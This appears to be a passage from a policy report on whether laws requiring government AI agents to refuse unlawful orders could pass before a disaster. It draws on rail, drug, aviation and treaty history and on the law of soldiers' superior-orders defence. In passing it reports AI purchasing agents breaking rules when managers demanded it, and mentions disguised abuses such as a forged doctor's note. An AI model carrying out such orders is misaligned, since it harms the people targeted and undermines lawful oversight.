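| No US statute on rail safety | Disaster without a statute | East Palestine derailment, more than $2 billion in costs | None after 45 months | Proposals on crew size |
| US Wireless Ship Act, June 1910 | Event-driven | Collision at sea in which radio saved about 1,500 people | 17 months | Radio sets on some liners |
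| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, September 1987 | Event-driven | Discovery of the ozone hole | 28 months | A framework treaty from March 1985 |
| US recombinant-DNA guidelines, June 1976 | Anticipatory | Possible escape of altered microbes | No event | Scientists' own proposals from 1974 and 1975 |
| Protocol on blinding laser weapons, October 1995 | Anticipatory | Possible mass blinding of soldiers | No event | A Swedish and Swiss proposal from 1986 |
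| US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, May 2008 | Anticipatory | Possible misuse of genetic tests | No event | A bill from 1995 |

### Laws that followed deaths

When the Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, it carried more lifeboats than the law required. British rules set the number by tonnage, and the top category began at 10,000 tons, so the 46,000-ton Titanic needed only 16 boats. It had 20, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. British officials had been reviewing the rule since 1911 without changing it. Another ship, the Californian, was near enough to see the Titanic's distress rockets, but its only radio operator had gone to bed. Three months after the sinking, Congress required larger passenger ships to keep a constant radio watch. In January 1914 a conference in London agreed that passenger ships must have lifeboat places for everyone on board.

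The United States already had a law on ship radio before the Titanic sank, prompted by a successful rescue. In January 1909 two passenger ships, the Republic and the Florida, collided in fog off Nantucket. The Republic's operator called for help by radio, and all but six of about 1,500 people survived. In 1910 Congress required ships carrying fifty or more people on longer voyages to have a radio and an operator, but it did not require anyone to listen around the clock. Congress tightened the law after the Titanic disaster. Laws requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders could also begin with a success, if an AI agent's refusal visibly stopped a serious crime.

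In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company hadn't tested the mixture for safety, and the law didn't require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. The deaths led Congress to pass it within eight months and to add the clause people now remember it for, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

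The Federal Aviation Act took longer. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying where controllers did not separate traffic, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. Four months before the crash, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a better system. Congress passed a modest law in 1957, setting up a board to develop new equipment. Then, in April and May 1958, military jets hit two more airliners and 61 people died. Congress passed the Act that August, creating a single aviation agency. Kingdon's view that a focusing event needs other factors alongside it to change policy fits this case better than the idea that one crash led to one law.

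The Bhopal gas leak shows that a disaster in one country can lead to a law in another. Union Carbide, an American company, part-owned the Indian plant and made the same chemical in West Virginia. A leak of a different chemical there sent more than 100 people to hospital in August 1985. Several states and cities already gave residents a right to know about dangerous chemicals nearby. Congress required disclosure nationwide in 1986, but did not require companies to make their plants safer until 1990.

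The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 changed international law even faster. Within five months, states had agreed on two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them. The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined "warning shots" for AI governance, credits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had the experts, the lawyers and the trust of both Cold War blocs. The newsletter also notes that the Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but produced only a non-binding action plan. The IAEA existed in 2011 too, so an able institution can't be the whole explanation. Another reason may be that Chernobyl exposed the lack of any general duty to warn neighbouring countries, an obvious gap that the 1986 treaty had already filled by the time of Fukushima.

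On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Automatic train control, which stops a train when the driver doesn't, would have prevented the crash, and the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such systems since 1969. Both chambers of Congress had already passed versions of a rail safety bill before the crash, and the President signed the final law 34 days after it. The law required railroads to install the equipment by 2015, and they finished in 2020.

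All six disaster-driven rules were preceded by a bill, a guideline or a law elsewhere, so the delays in the table are misleading. Congress required train control 34 days after Chatsworth but 39 years after the safety board first asked for it, and people kept dying during those years in collisions it would have prevented. Supporters of order-refusal rules published their clauses in 2025. If they have to wait as long as the safety board did, a disaster may explain when the law passes, but not why it took so long.

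### East Palestine, where no law has followed

A freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. According to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*, a defective wheel bearing overheated and failed, 38 cars left the track, and some caught fire. Eleven cars carried hazardous material. Days later, a controlled burn of the chemicals in five tank cars sent a dark cloud over the town.

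The derailment killed nobody at the time. Residents blame it for cancers and other illnesses, although nobody has proved the connection (Hurt, 2026, *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain*). Norfolk Southern, the railroad, says it has spent more than $2 billion on compensation and litigation. That cost puts the accident just over the threshold for a disaster.

The 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, met many of the conditions for a new law in Kingdon's theory. The pictures were dramatic, Congress held numerous hearings, and members of both parties, including JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, sponsored a Railway Safety Act. But that Congress ended without passing the bill, which stalled for years while the railroads fought it.

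The House transport committee revived the bill in May 2026, largely because the politics had changed. President Trump had endorsed it, and the committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) links the endorsement to Trump's pursuit of union support in the midterm elections. The committee then approved the whole package by 62 to 2, according to the transit association APTA's *H.R. 8870, The BUILD America 250 Act Public Transportation Amendments Adopted* (2026).

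The Senate was less keen on the rail measure. In July the Transportation Secretary asked senators to attach it to either the full package or a short extension of existing law. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the Senate committees responsible, was leaning against putting it in an extension. On 2 September Trump signed an extension that keeps current transport policy in force until 11 December (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*).

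A month later, an editorial in a local newspaper, Morning Journal's *Rail safety reform should not be a matter of partisan politics* (2026), complained that politicians had "sat on their hands" since the derailment. It welcomed a much smaller bill to raise the pay of federal rail inspectors as "a starting point, at least". Congress had still not passed the full package in late November, when business leaders in Utah called on it to do so, according to *The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11* (2026) in South Valley Ledger, an automated local news site.

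Some rail safety rules changed without a new statute. In 2024 federal regulators issued one rule requiring two-person crews on most trains and another requiring railroads to tell emergency services what a train is carrying. The agencies used powers they already had, and they had begun work on both rules before the derailment. An agency with authority over AI could likewise act without a new law from Congress and require AI to refuse unlawful orders, though a President who disliked the rule could have it withdrawn.

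Chatsworth and East Palestine are a useful comparison because they involved the same industry, regulator and Congress, fifteen years apart. Chatsworth killed 25 people, while East Palestine left behind illnesses of uncertain cause. When Chatsworth happened in 2008, the bill had already passed both chambers in some form, whereas after East Palestine in 2023, sponsors had to start drafting one. Cost doesn't distinguish the two cases. Railroads spent more than $10 billion on train control, which the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated would cost roughly twenty times its safety benefits. The railroads' trade association similarly complains that the new measure's mandates will raise costs "with no proven safety benefit".

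That complaint is partly justified for the two-person crew mandate, since the train that derailed had a crew of three. Unions had wanted the mandate for years. As Birkland would predict, supporters used the derailment to argue for a solution they already favoured, and the mismatch gave opponents an argument. Supporters of order-refusal rules would face the same problem after an AI disaster in which nobody had given an unlawful order.

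If Congress passes the Railway Safety Act, its provisions will be a response to the derailment, but an election campaign will explain much of the timing.

### Rules that came first

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in June 1976.

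The guidelines bound only institutions that took the agency's money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to private companies, but none passed, partly because scientists who now thought the danger small lobbied against them. The agency then relaxed its guidelines as experience grew. Congress's failure to pass a statute weakens Asilomar as proof that governments can regulate early. Still, the case suits O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal to attach a condition to agencies' funds for AI agents, which would also bind only those who want the money.

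Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts, who described what it would mean for thousands of soldiers to come home blind. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had used such weapons on a large scale, though several were developing them, and the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser shortly before the vote. The ban is narrow enough that armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, and it does not cover blinding as a side effect of using them.

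The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids US health insurers and most employers to use people's genetic information against them. Representative Louise Slaughter, who had a degree in microbiology, introduced the first version in 1995. There were few documented cases of such discrimination, though one railroad secretly tested workers' blood for a genetic trait and paid $2.2 million to settle the resulting claims. Supporters relied mainly on the prediction that people would refuse useful tests for fear of losing their insurance or jobs. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in 2003 and again in 2005, but House leaders never brought it to a vote. The House passed it 414 to 1 in 2008, after control of the chamber had changed hands. The law doesn't cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance.

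These three rules covered only a small part of the danger people feared, and their supporters accepted that limit to get them adopted early. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the short version of an order-refusal rule, covering government agents, flagrant crimes and orders that a court has already held unlawful.

The ozone treaty falls between the two groups, because it followed a clear warning but no one had counted any deaths. Scientists first suggested in 1974 that industrial chemicals called CFCs could thin the ozone layer. Researchers announced a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. The Option Space treats the hole as the warning that overcame ten years of successful lobbying by industry. The discovery surely helped, but this account is a little too simple. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and states signed a framework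 treaty two months before the discovery was published. The newsletter also mentions the Antarctic and Outer Space Treaties as agreements that preceded any major disaster. It says agreement on AI will probably be harder, citing domestic competition, political polarisation and the growing treatment of AI as a security matter.

### How officials notice a problem early

Rob DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* is the main political-science account of early action. It examines what he calls "anticipatory problems", which draw attention because of harm people expect, which may be catastrophic, rather than harm that is already happening. His cases are nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming.

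Kingdon said officials learn about problems from events, evaluations, and statistics, or "indicators". According to Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster*, DeLeo considers indicators the most promising of the three for early action. Officials learn from an event only after the harm, and an evaluation needs an existing policy, but experts can use indicators to project a trend. With bird flu, for example, officials could count infections and deaths abroad and prepare before the virus spread among people at home. But someone has to persuade officials that the numbers are signs of an emerging crisis, while rivals argue that they aren't.

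There are plenty of possible indicators for AI agents, including Hall's test of how models respond to authoritarian requests and the federal inventory of AI uses. The closest match to a count of bird-flu deaths would be the number of unlawful orders that government AI agents had received and carried out. Agencies could count these only if they kept the logs and had lawyers read them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should rely on prediction, simulation and historical experience as well as harms already observed, and favours a system for reporting adverse events after AI models go into use. Such a system would supply better indicators, but an agency that misused its own AI agents would have strong reason not to report it.

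DeLeo also explains why politicians neglect preparation. Governments spend far more on relief than on preparedness, people find it hard to think about the future, and nobody sees the disasters that preparation prevents. He points out that nobody could show that planning for bird flu had worked, because no outbreak came. Success would be slightly easier to show for order-refusal rules, because an agent can leave a record when it refuses an order. Supporters could eventually point to particular orders that the rule had stopped.

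Congress recognized the dangers in DeLeo's three subjects, but it responded mostly with money rather than restrictions. In 2003 it paid for research on nanotechnology, including its risks. In December 2005, when bird flu had killed fewer than a hundred people worldwide and none in the United States, it approved $3.8 billion for preparations. The House passed a cap on greenhouse gases in 2009, by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it, and the law Congress eventually enacted in 2022 consisted mostly of subsidies. Before a disaster, Congress would probably be more willing to fund testing of AI agents than to require them to refuse unlawful orders.

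### Five conditions for acting early

The three anticipatory rules in the table did restrain people. Comparing them with the disaster-driven rules suggests five conditions that make this easier:

- No powerful group bears most of the cost.
- Experts have organised around a specific proposal.
- Compliance is cheap.
- The conduct provokes moral revulsion.
- The group under regulation is small.

The cost condition comes from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued in 1980 that when a rule benefits everyone a little and costs one group a lot, that group will organise against it and the beneficiaries will not organise to defend it. He thought such rules usually need a scandal or a skilled advocate to pass. A small group is easier to regulate but feels the cost more keenly, so conditions on the list can conflict. Small size therefore helps only if the group has little to lose, as armies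 did from a ban on blinding lasers.

Order-refusal rules for US government agents can be scored 1 for each condition that is met, ½ for each that is partly met and 0 for each that is not met.

Laws requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders score 0, their worst result, on how much the affected parties would lose. The companies that sell the models would lose little, since they already train them to refuse many requests. The executive branch would lose the most, and the President can veto the bill. A President might sign anyway, to bind successors or because the rule was part of a spending bill that the government needed. Still, the President would normally have to agree to the limit on presidential power, whereas railroads, drug companies and insurers did not have to agree to the rules that restrained them.

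Experts have drafted clauses, held a workshop and published replies to objections. But legal scholars don't build the agents, whereas the biologists at Asilomar ran the laboratories in question and could start following their own advice the next day. Nor do legal scholars have the kind of standing the Red Cross had built with armies over a century. They also still disagree about how strictly an agent should follow the law and whose interpretation it should use. This factor therefore scores ½.

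Complying with the anticipatory rules only required not doing something. An army complied with the laser protocol by not building a weapon, and an insurer complies with the genetics law by not using a test result. An order-refusal rule requires a machine to do something reliably, which makes it more like train control, and the railroads needed twelve years for that. But an explicit instruction to obey the law cut violations sharply in the copyright tests described earlier, and adding one takes almost no effort. A duty of reasonable care would be easy to meet, while a duty to pass a test that also covers disguised orders might be impossible at present. Compliance therefore also scores ½.

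The right example can easily arouse revulsion. Most people, whatever their politics, would be appalled by a prison computer that helped a warden blind a man. But many would also dislike the idea of software refusing an elected government, and supporters of the party in power tend to see abuse of power as something the other party does. Anyone can imagine being blinded by a laser, but few people expect to be the target of an unlawful order. Revulsion also gets ½.

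The group is small, since a few companies build the leading models and a rule confined to the federal government would apply to a known list of agencies. An agency could avoid the companies' safeguards by running a model with openly published weights, but the rule would still cover it and Congress would still control its budget. This condition scores 1.

Order-refusal rules score 2½ out of 5. The laser protocol scores 5. The recombinant-DNA guidelines get about 3½, because the biologists bore much of the cost themselves, secure laboratories were expensive, and public alarm was limited. The genetics law also gets about 3½, losing a point because it covers thousands of employers and half a point because the conduct worried people more than it disgusted them. Train control gets 2, for its organised experts and small number of railroads. Order-refusal rules are thus closer to train control, which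 was adopted only after 39 years and a crash. The scores are matters of judgement, though, and someone who thinks compliance is cheap and that a President might well sign such a law would give order-refusal rules 3½, the same as the recombinant-DNA guidelines and the genetics law, which both came early.

Another reason to distrust the comparison is that anyone who scores the historical cases already knows how they ended. A scorer may assume that states gave up little by banning laser weapons because they accepted the ban, but before 1995, officers who expected to fight with lasers might have considered the loss significant.

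### What twelve cases can show

Two cases in the table, the laser protocol and the genetics law, show that binding safety rules can come before a disaster, even if such cases are unusual. The recombinant-DNA guidelines are a weaker example because they worked through funding.

The table includes six disaster-driven rules and three anticipatory ones because those cases are famous and useful for comparison, so the two-to-one ratio isn't evidence of how often rules come early. The table also can't show how quickly laws follow disasters. All six disaster-driven rules came within 26 months, but people probably wouldn't attribute a law to an accident that happened ten years earlier.

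All six disaster-driven rules had predecessors, but even this pattern, the most regular one, is weaker evidence than it looks. If only 61% of all such rules had predecessors, a random sample of six would still have about a 5% chance of containing only rules with predecessors. So even if these six were a random sample, they would be compatible with nearly four in ten disaster-driven rules having no predecessor. They are not a random sample, which weakens the evidence further.

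The five conditions face a similar problem. Suppose a yes-or-no trait has nothing to do with timing and is as likely to be present as absent. The chance that it perfectly separates the three anticipatory rules from the six disaster-driven ones is 2 × (½)⁹, or 1 in 256. But a historian who considered fifty such traits, each independent of the others, would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The five conditions have more support than a trait found this way, because Wilson's argument about costs predates most of these cases. They are still hypotheses, and a fair test would need somebody to score proposals before knowing what happened to them.

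Such a test would also need early proposals that failed without any disaster to revive them, which are missing from the table. The bills on recombinant DNA are an example, and there must be many more, because most bills fail. Leaving them out makes early action look more common than it is. The record shows that an order-refusal rule could come before a disaster, but without the failures it doesn't show how likely that is.

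## How did the human duty to refuse unlawful orders become law?

The soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders is the closest historical parallel to an order-refusal rule for government AI agents, because both restrain the state that writes them. When Congress requires railroads to install train control, by contrast, it restrains somebody else. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan draw the parallel with soldiers using a hypothetical from a 2024 Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders Seal Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, but AI agents in their place would have no such duty and no fear of prison.

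Many people trace this duty to the Nuremberg trials, but Prussia had a version of it a century earlier.

Lawmakers have mostly written the duty indirectly, by limiting a defence. A soldier on trial for killing a prisoner may say that an officer ordered it. *Defense of Superior Orders Before Military Commissions* (Insco, 2003) describes three ways the law can treat this defence. It can always accept it, so that only the officer is guilty. It can always reject it, though perhaps with a lighter sentence. Or it can accept it unless any ordinary person would have known the order was illegal. Under this last approach, called the manifest-illegality rule, a soldier who receives a plainly illegal order must refuse it or risk punishment.

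### A German rule that came first

Germany's military penal code took effect on 1 October 1872. Under section 47, normally only the superior who gave a criminal order was responsible. But a subordinate who obeyed was also punishable if he went beyond the order or knew that it aimed at a crime. The next section ruled out conscience and religion as excuses for breaking the law, according to *Military Penal Code for the German Empire* (1873), a translation by Major W. Winthrop of the US Army. The duty to refuse therefore depended on criminal law rather than the soldier's own morality.

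In 1948 the Nuremberg Military Tribunal traced the clause's history through nineteenth-century German law while judging leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that murdered Jews and others in the occupied Soviet Union. Prussia's code of 1845 punished a subordinate who carried out an order knowing that it obviously aimed at a crime. Saxony copied the provision in 1867 and Baden in 1870. Bavaria went further in 1869, making subordinates responsible as a rule and immune only as an exception. In 1872 the Reichstag, the German parliament, rejected Bismarck's proposal to narrow this responsibility.

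This history includes no massacre. Germany had just fought a war with France, but the Reichstag took the rule's wording from a code 27 years older. The judges had a reason to stress the rule's age, since the defendants complained of being tried under new law, but the 1872 text supports the judges. Parliament adopted the rule as a precaution, against the wishes of the head of government, which counts against the view that states accept such limits only after a disaster.

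The German precedent counts for less than it first appears to, because the rule did little to constrain the state. The army's own courts enforced it, so the government could decide how strictly to apply it. The rule stayed in force under the Nazis, and the Nuremberg Military Tribunal quoted a leading German commentator who wrote in 1940 that blind obedience did not exist in military life. The Einsatzgruppen still killed more than a million people. Shortly before the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, Hitler's high command had told the army that it need not prosecute soldiers for crimes against civilians there. A government could similarly make a rule requiring AI agents to refuse unlawful orders ineffective if it alone tested the agents and decided whether they passed.

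The best-known use of the German rule came after the First World War. On 27 June 1918 a German submarine sank the Canadian hospital ship Llandovery Castle, then rammed and shot at the lifeboats. The attack killed 234 people, many of them nurses, according to *Massacre of Canadian Army Medical Corps personnel*. Survivors in a single boat reported what had happened. The captain evaded capture. In July 1921 a court in Leipzig sentenced two of his lieutenants to four years in prison each, according to The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921), but both soon escaped.

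The Leipzig judges held that a subordinate can normally assume an order is legal, but not when everybody, including him, knows that it is "without any doubt whatever against the law" (Nuremberg Military Tribunal, *German Precedent on Superior Order Doctrine*). Six weeks earlier, the same court had acquitted another submarine commander, Karl Neumann, of sinking the hospital ship Dover Castle. He had acted on orders from the German Admiralty, which had told its officers that the enemy was misusing hospital ships, and the court accepted that he believed the orders were lawful. The Allies had forced Germany to hold these trials, but the judges applied existing German law.

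### Britain and the United States changed direction

American courts began with a stricter rule. In 1799 a US Navy captain, George Little, seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port, as President John Adams had ordered. Congress had authorised seizing only ships sailing to French ports, and in 1804 the Supreme Court made Little pay damages. According to Lippman (2001), in *Humanitarian Law*, Chief Justice Marshall first thought obedience should protect Little but gave way to his colleagues. The case partly supports scholars who want AI agents to be able to refuse an order that the President has declared lawful, because the President's reading of a statute did not protect the officer who relied on it. But the Court awarded damages afterwards, which intrudes less on a president than refusing the order.

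In 1849 the Court also upheld a commander's punishment of a marine, who was flogged and kept in irons for questioning orders. American servicemen could thus suffer for obeying orders or for refusing them. After the Civil War, judges settled on something close to the German rule. A Tennessee court in 1866 denied protection to a soldier if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have recognised the order as illegal. A year later a federal court used a similar test in the case of a man soldiers had arrested during riots after Lincoln's assassination. Courts can make law only when somebody brings a case, so their rules always follow some harm, but that harm can be as small as one wrongful arrest.

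Then both armies loosened the rule. Lassa Oppenheim, an international lawyer at Cambridge, believed that only commanders were to blame for crimes committed under orders. He wrote this into the British army's manual, and the US Army copied it in 1914. Hugh Bellot, another British lawyer, objected that this would leave only the Kaiser guilty, and pointed out that the manual had no statutory force. The British government didn't apply the manual's rule to Germans. In June 1921 the Attorney General told Parliament that superior orders were not a defense to a criminal charge in British law, as Hansard (1921) records.

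The US Army kept the complete defence of superior orders in its manual on the laws of war until 15 November 1944. Insco attributes the change to the approaching trials, because the United States could not deny the defence to Axis prisoners while offering it to its own troops. American soldiers had never had the full defence, because the separate manual for courts-martial had included the "ordinary sense" test since at least 1928. But the victors tightened their rule mainly to punish an enemy, and accepted limits on themselves in order to do so. Nobody will have a similar reason to require AI agents to refuse unlawful orders unless a foreign government's AI agents commit the first major crime.

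The Charter of the Nuremberg court, which the Allies signed in August 1945, allowed superior orders only as grounds for a lighter sentence. The United Nations' International Law Commission restated this rule in the 1950 Nuremberg Principles, adding that the person must have had a real moral choice to be held responsible. These strict rules were clearly a response to disaster. According to *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders* (Takemura, 2015), they have survived mainly in international courts that try leaders, while most national systems kept the milder test. The 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court took a middle position. It excuses a subordinate who had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, provided the order was not manifestly unlawful. It treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

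### Kafr Qasim and My Lai

On 29 October 1956, as Israel attacked Egypt, an Israeli brigade commander brought forward the nightly curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border. Many villagers were still at work and didn't know about the change. Border police at Kafr Qasim shot them as they came home, killing 49 people, according to Al-Monitor (2016). In neighbouring villages, most officers under the same orders let latecomers go home.

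Military censors tried to suppress the news. Akevot, an Israeli group that collects archives on the conflict, credits two people with making it public anyway. Latif Dory, an official of a left-wing party, reached the village after three days. He later took statements from the wounded in hospital, and a newspaper published them on 20 November. Tawfik Toubi, a member of parliament, then sent hundreds of people a letter describing the massacre.

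A military court convicted eight men in October 1958. The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, said that manifest illegality must "wave like a black flag" over an order. *Black flag at a crossroads*, a study of the trial, credits it with establishing the doctrine in Israeli military law, but the rule was already in the criminal code that Britain had issued for Palestine. That code, printed in the Palestine Gazette (1936), excused acts done in obedience to an order "unless the order is manifestly unlawful". Nigeria's criminal code, which CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order* dates to 1916, has the same clause. TIME reported that the judges acknowledged at the time that they had inherited the rule from the British. The massacre made Israeli soldiers aware of a duty that had been an obscure clause in a colonial code.

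It did less to restrain the people who give orders. An appeal court shortened the sentences of the men who had obeyed to between three and 14 years. A subordinate testified that the brigade commander, Issachar Shadmi, had ordered the shootings. Shadmi was tried separately, and the court acquitted him of all the killings and fined him ten Israeli cents for changing the curfew without authority.

American law followed a similar course. On 16 March 1968 US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and the army reported a victory. A year later Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the killings from men who were there, wrote to officials and members of Congress. The journalist Seymour Hersh published the story in November 1969. At his court-martial, Lieutenant William Calley claimed he had been following orders. The court convicted him in 1971 under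 the "ordinary sense" test, which military courts had also used against an airman who shot a prisoner during the Korean War. A military appeal court later found that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known the order was illegal, as War on the Rocks recounts. President Nixon had ordered Calley moved from prison to house arrest the day after his sentencing.

The rule on unlawful orders did not change after My Lai, because it already covered what Calley had done. But training did change in 1974, when the Defense Department set up a programme to teach the laws of war in every service and to make troops report violations.

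Minow (2007), in *The Dilemma of the Superior Orders Defence*, doubts that denying soldiers the excuse of following orders prevents many atrocities. Citing research such as Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, she argues that ordinary soldiers are poorly placed to resist and that armies should focus on preventing bad orders. Her objection may also apply to software, even though it rests partly on human psychology, because the AI purchasing agents described earlier broke rules when managers demanded it. Developers' ability to test an agent thousands of times before anyone gives it a real order, which no army can do with a soldier, is a better reason to expect more from a rule for AI.

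### Orders that may or may not be lawful

The manifest-illegality rule has to work for soldiers who have little time and limited information. It therefore starts from a presumption that orders are lawful, which only an obvious crime overcomes. Simplified, American military law treats the possible cases like this:

| Order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly unlawful | Guilty | Not guilty |
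| Unlawful, but not plainly | Excused, unless the soldier knew | Not guilty, if a court agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Lawful | Not guilty | Guilty of disobedience |

The middle row covers doubtful orders, where soldiers have more reason to obey. They are safe if they obey, unless a prosecutor can show they knew the order was illegal, whereas refusing carries the risk that a court will later disagree with them. Insco's example is an order to shell a museum. The law on museums is less clear than the law on hospitals, so a court would probably excuse the gunner and hold the officer responsible. It would also excuse a gunner who shelled a hospital because his superior had falsely assured him that the enemy was using it as a command post.

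The American Constitution Society (2018) says that subordinates in the US forces who doubt an order can ask for clarification or raise legal concerns, but there is a strong presumption that they will then carry it out. The Israeli judgment likewise excluded orders whose illegality is merely formal or obscure from the duty to refuse, according to Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*.

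People can still disagree about whether an order is obviously unlawful. In a dispute described by Just Security, Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's domestic security service, argued in 2023 that an airstrike that May was manifestly unlawful because commanders knew in advance that it would kill about ten innocent civilians. The commanders evidently disagreed. Military lawyers make such disagreements more likely, because an order they have approved no longer looks like an obvious crime.

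A drafter could apply this standard to AI agents by requiring them to refuse only what an ordinary person would recognise as a crime. That would partly address the fear that software will second-guess elected officials. But the rule would not cover abuse disguised as routine work, like the loyalty-database fix and the forged doctor's note described earlier.

A legislature could also reasonably require more of an AI agent than of a soldier. The law excuses soldiers who obey orders of doubtful legality because they can't look up the law under fire, and because hesitation can get people killed. Neither reason applies to an agent that handles tax audits. The legislature could require it to pause where a soldier would have to obey, because it could check the statute and send a doubtful order to a human lawyer before acting.

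### Two statutes that followed disclosure

In two cases, the US Congress passed a law to restrain the executive branch after abuses became public. The first law was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. From 1945, telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams. The FBI began a programme to disrupt political groups in 1956, and the CIA began spying on the anti-war movement in 1967. In 1971, burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers. The journalist Seymour Hersh exposed the CIA's domestic spying in December 1974. Within weeks, the Senate created a committee under Frank Church, which spent more than a year documenting the abuses.

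With some exceptions, the 1978 law requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. It also makes unauthorised electronic surveillance by officials a crime. Presidents Ford and Carter both supported legislation of this kind, so a president can accept such a limit. Ford, however, had taken office because Watergate forced Nixon to resign.

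The second is the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. Late in 2003, American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and photographed themselves doing it. Joseph Darby, a soldier there, gave the pictures to army investigators in January 2004, and CBS broadcast some of them in April. Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner in Vietnam, proposed a ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody. The White House threatened a veto, but the Senate voted 90 to 9 for the ban.

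The same Act gave interrogators a defence if they had not known that a practice was unlawful and a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice counted in their favour. Congress had used the soldier's test for plainly illegal orders to protect officials who had followed government memoranda on interrogation. President Bush signed the law with a statement reserving his constitutional powers.

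| Abuse | Time hidden | Who forced disclosure | Legal response | Delay after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llandovery Castle, June 1918 | Days | Survivors | Convictions under existing law, July 1921 | 36 months |
| Kafr Qasim, October 1956 | 22 days | The wounded, a party official and a member of parliament | "Black flag" judgment, October 1958 | 23 months |
| My Lai, March 1968 | 20 months | A former soldier and a journalist | Conviction under existing law, March 1971 | 16 months |
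| Domestic spying, from 1945 | Up to 30 years | Burglars, journalists and the Senate | Surveillance law, October 1978 | 46 months after Hersh's article |
| Abu Ghraib, from October 2003 | 6 months | A soldier and journalists | Detainee law, December 2005 | 20 months |

The delay after disclosure varies much less than the time an abuse stays hidden. Killings leave bodies and witnesses, while people whose telegrams the government has copied usually never find out. Most of the AI abuses that worry legal scholars, such as politically targeted tax audits, are more like the telegram copying than the killings. The table probably understates how long such abuses stay hidden, since it can include only those that somebody exposed.

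The domestic spying meets this report's threshold for a disaster because it violated the rights of so many people. Abu Ghraib is less clear, because the photographs showed the abuse of a fairly small number of prisoners, but investigators also found abuse at other American prisons. If the photographs were the trigger for the 2005 law, then the law was event-driven, and Congress bound the executive branch after a scandal that fell short of a disaster.

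Disclosure can also lead Congress to loosen a rule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised wiretapping without the court orders that the 1978 law required, and Justice Department lawyers approved it. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. In 2008 Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers and gave legal immunity to the telephone companies that had helped.

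### The video of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling people still serving that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, and Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, were among them. The six didn't name a particular order, but the armed forces were then bombing boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs, and the President had sent National Guard troops into several American cities.

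President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". The Pentagon began investigating Kelly, who as a retired officer is still subject to military law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank. In February a grand jury declined to indict the six, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. The administration did not deny that troops must refuse plainly illegal orders. It argued that the President's orders were lawful and that the video would encourage troops to doubt them. This argument relied on the other part of the manifest-illegality rule, the presumption that orders are lawful.

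The six members did not mention AI in the video. The only clear link to AI is Slotkin, who in 2026 sponsored the bill described earlier to limit the Pentagon's use of it. The members were repeating a rule that American courts have applied since the 1860s, yet the President treated it as an attack on him. He would have at least as much reason to see a new rule for AI agents that way.

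## Which AI refusal rules already exist, and what prompted them?

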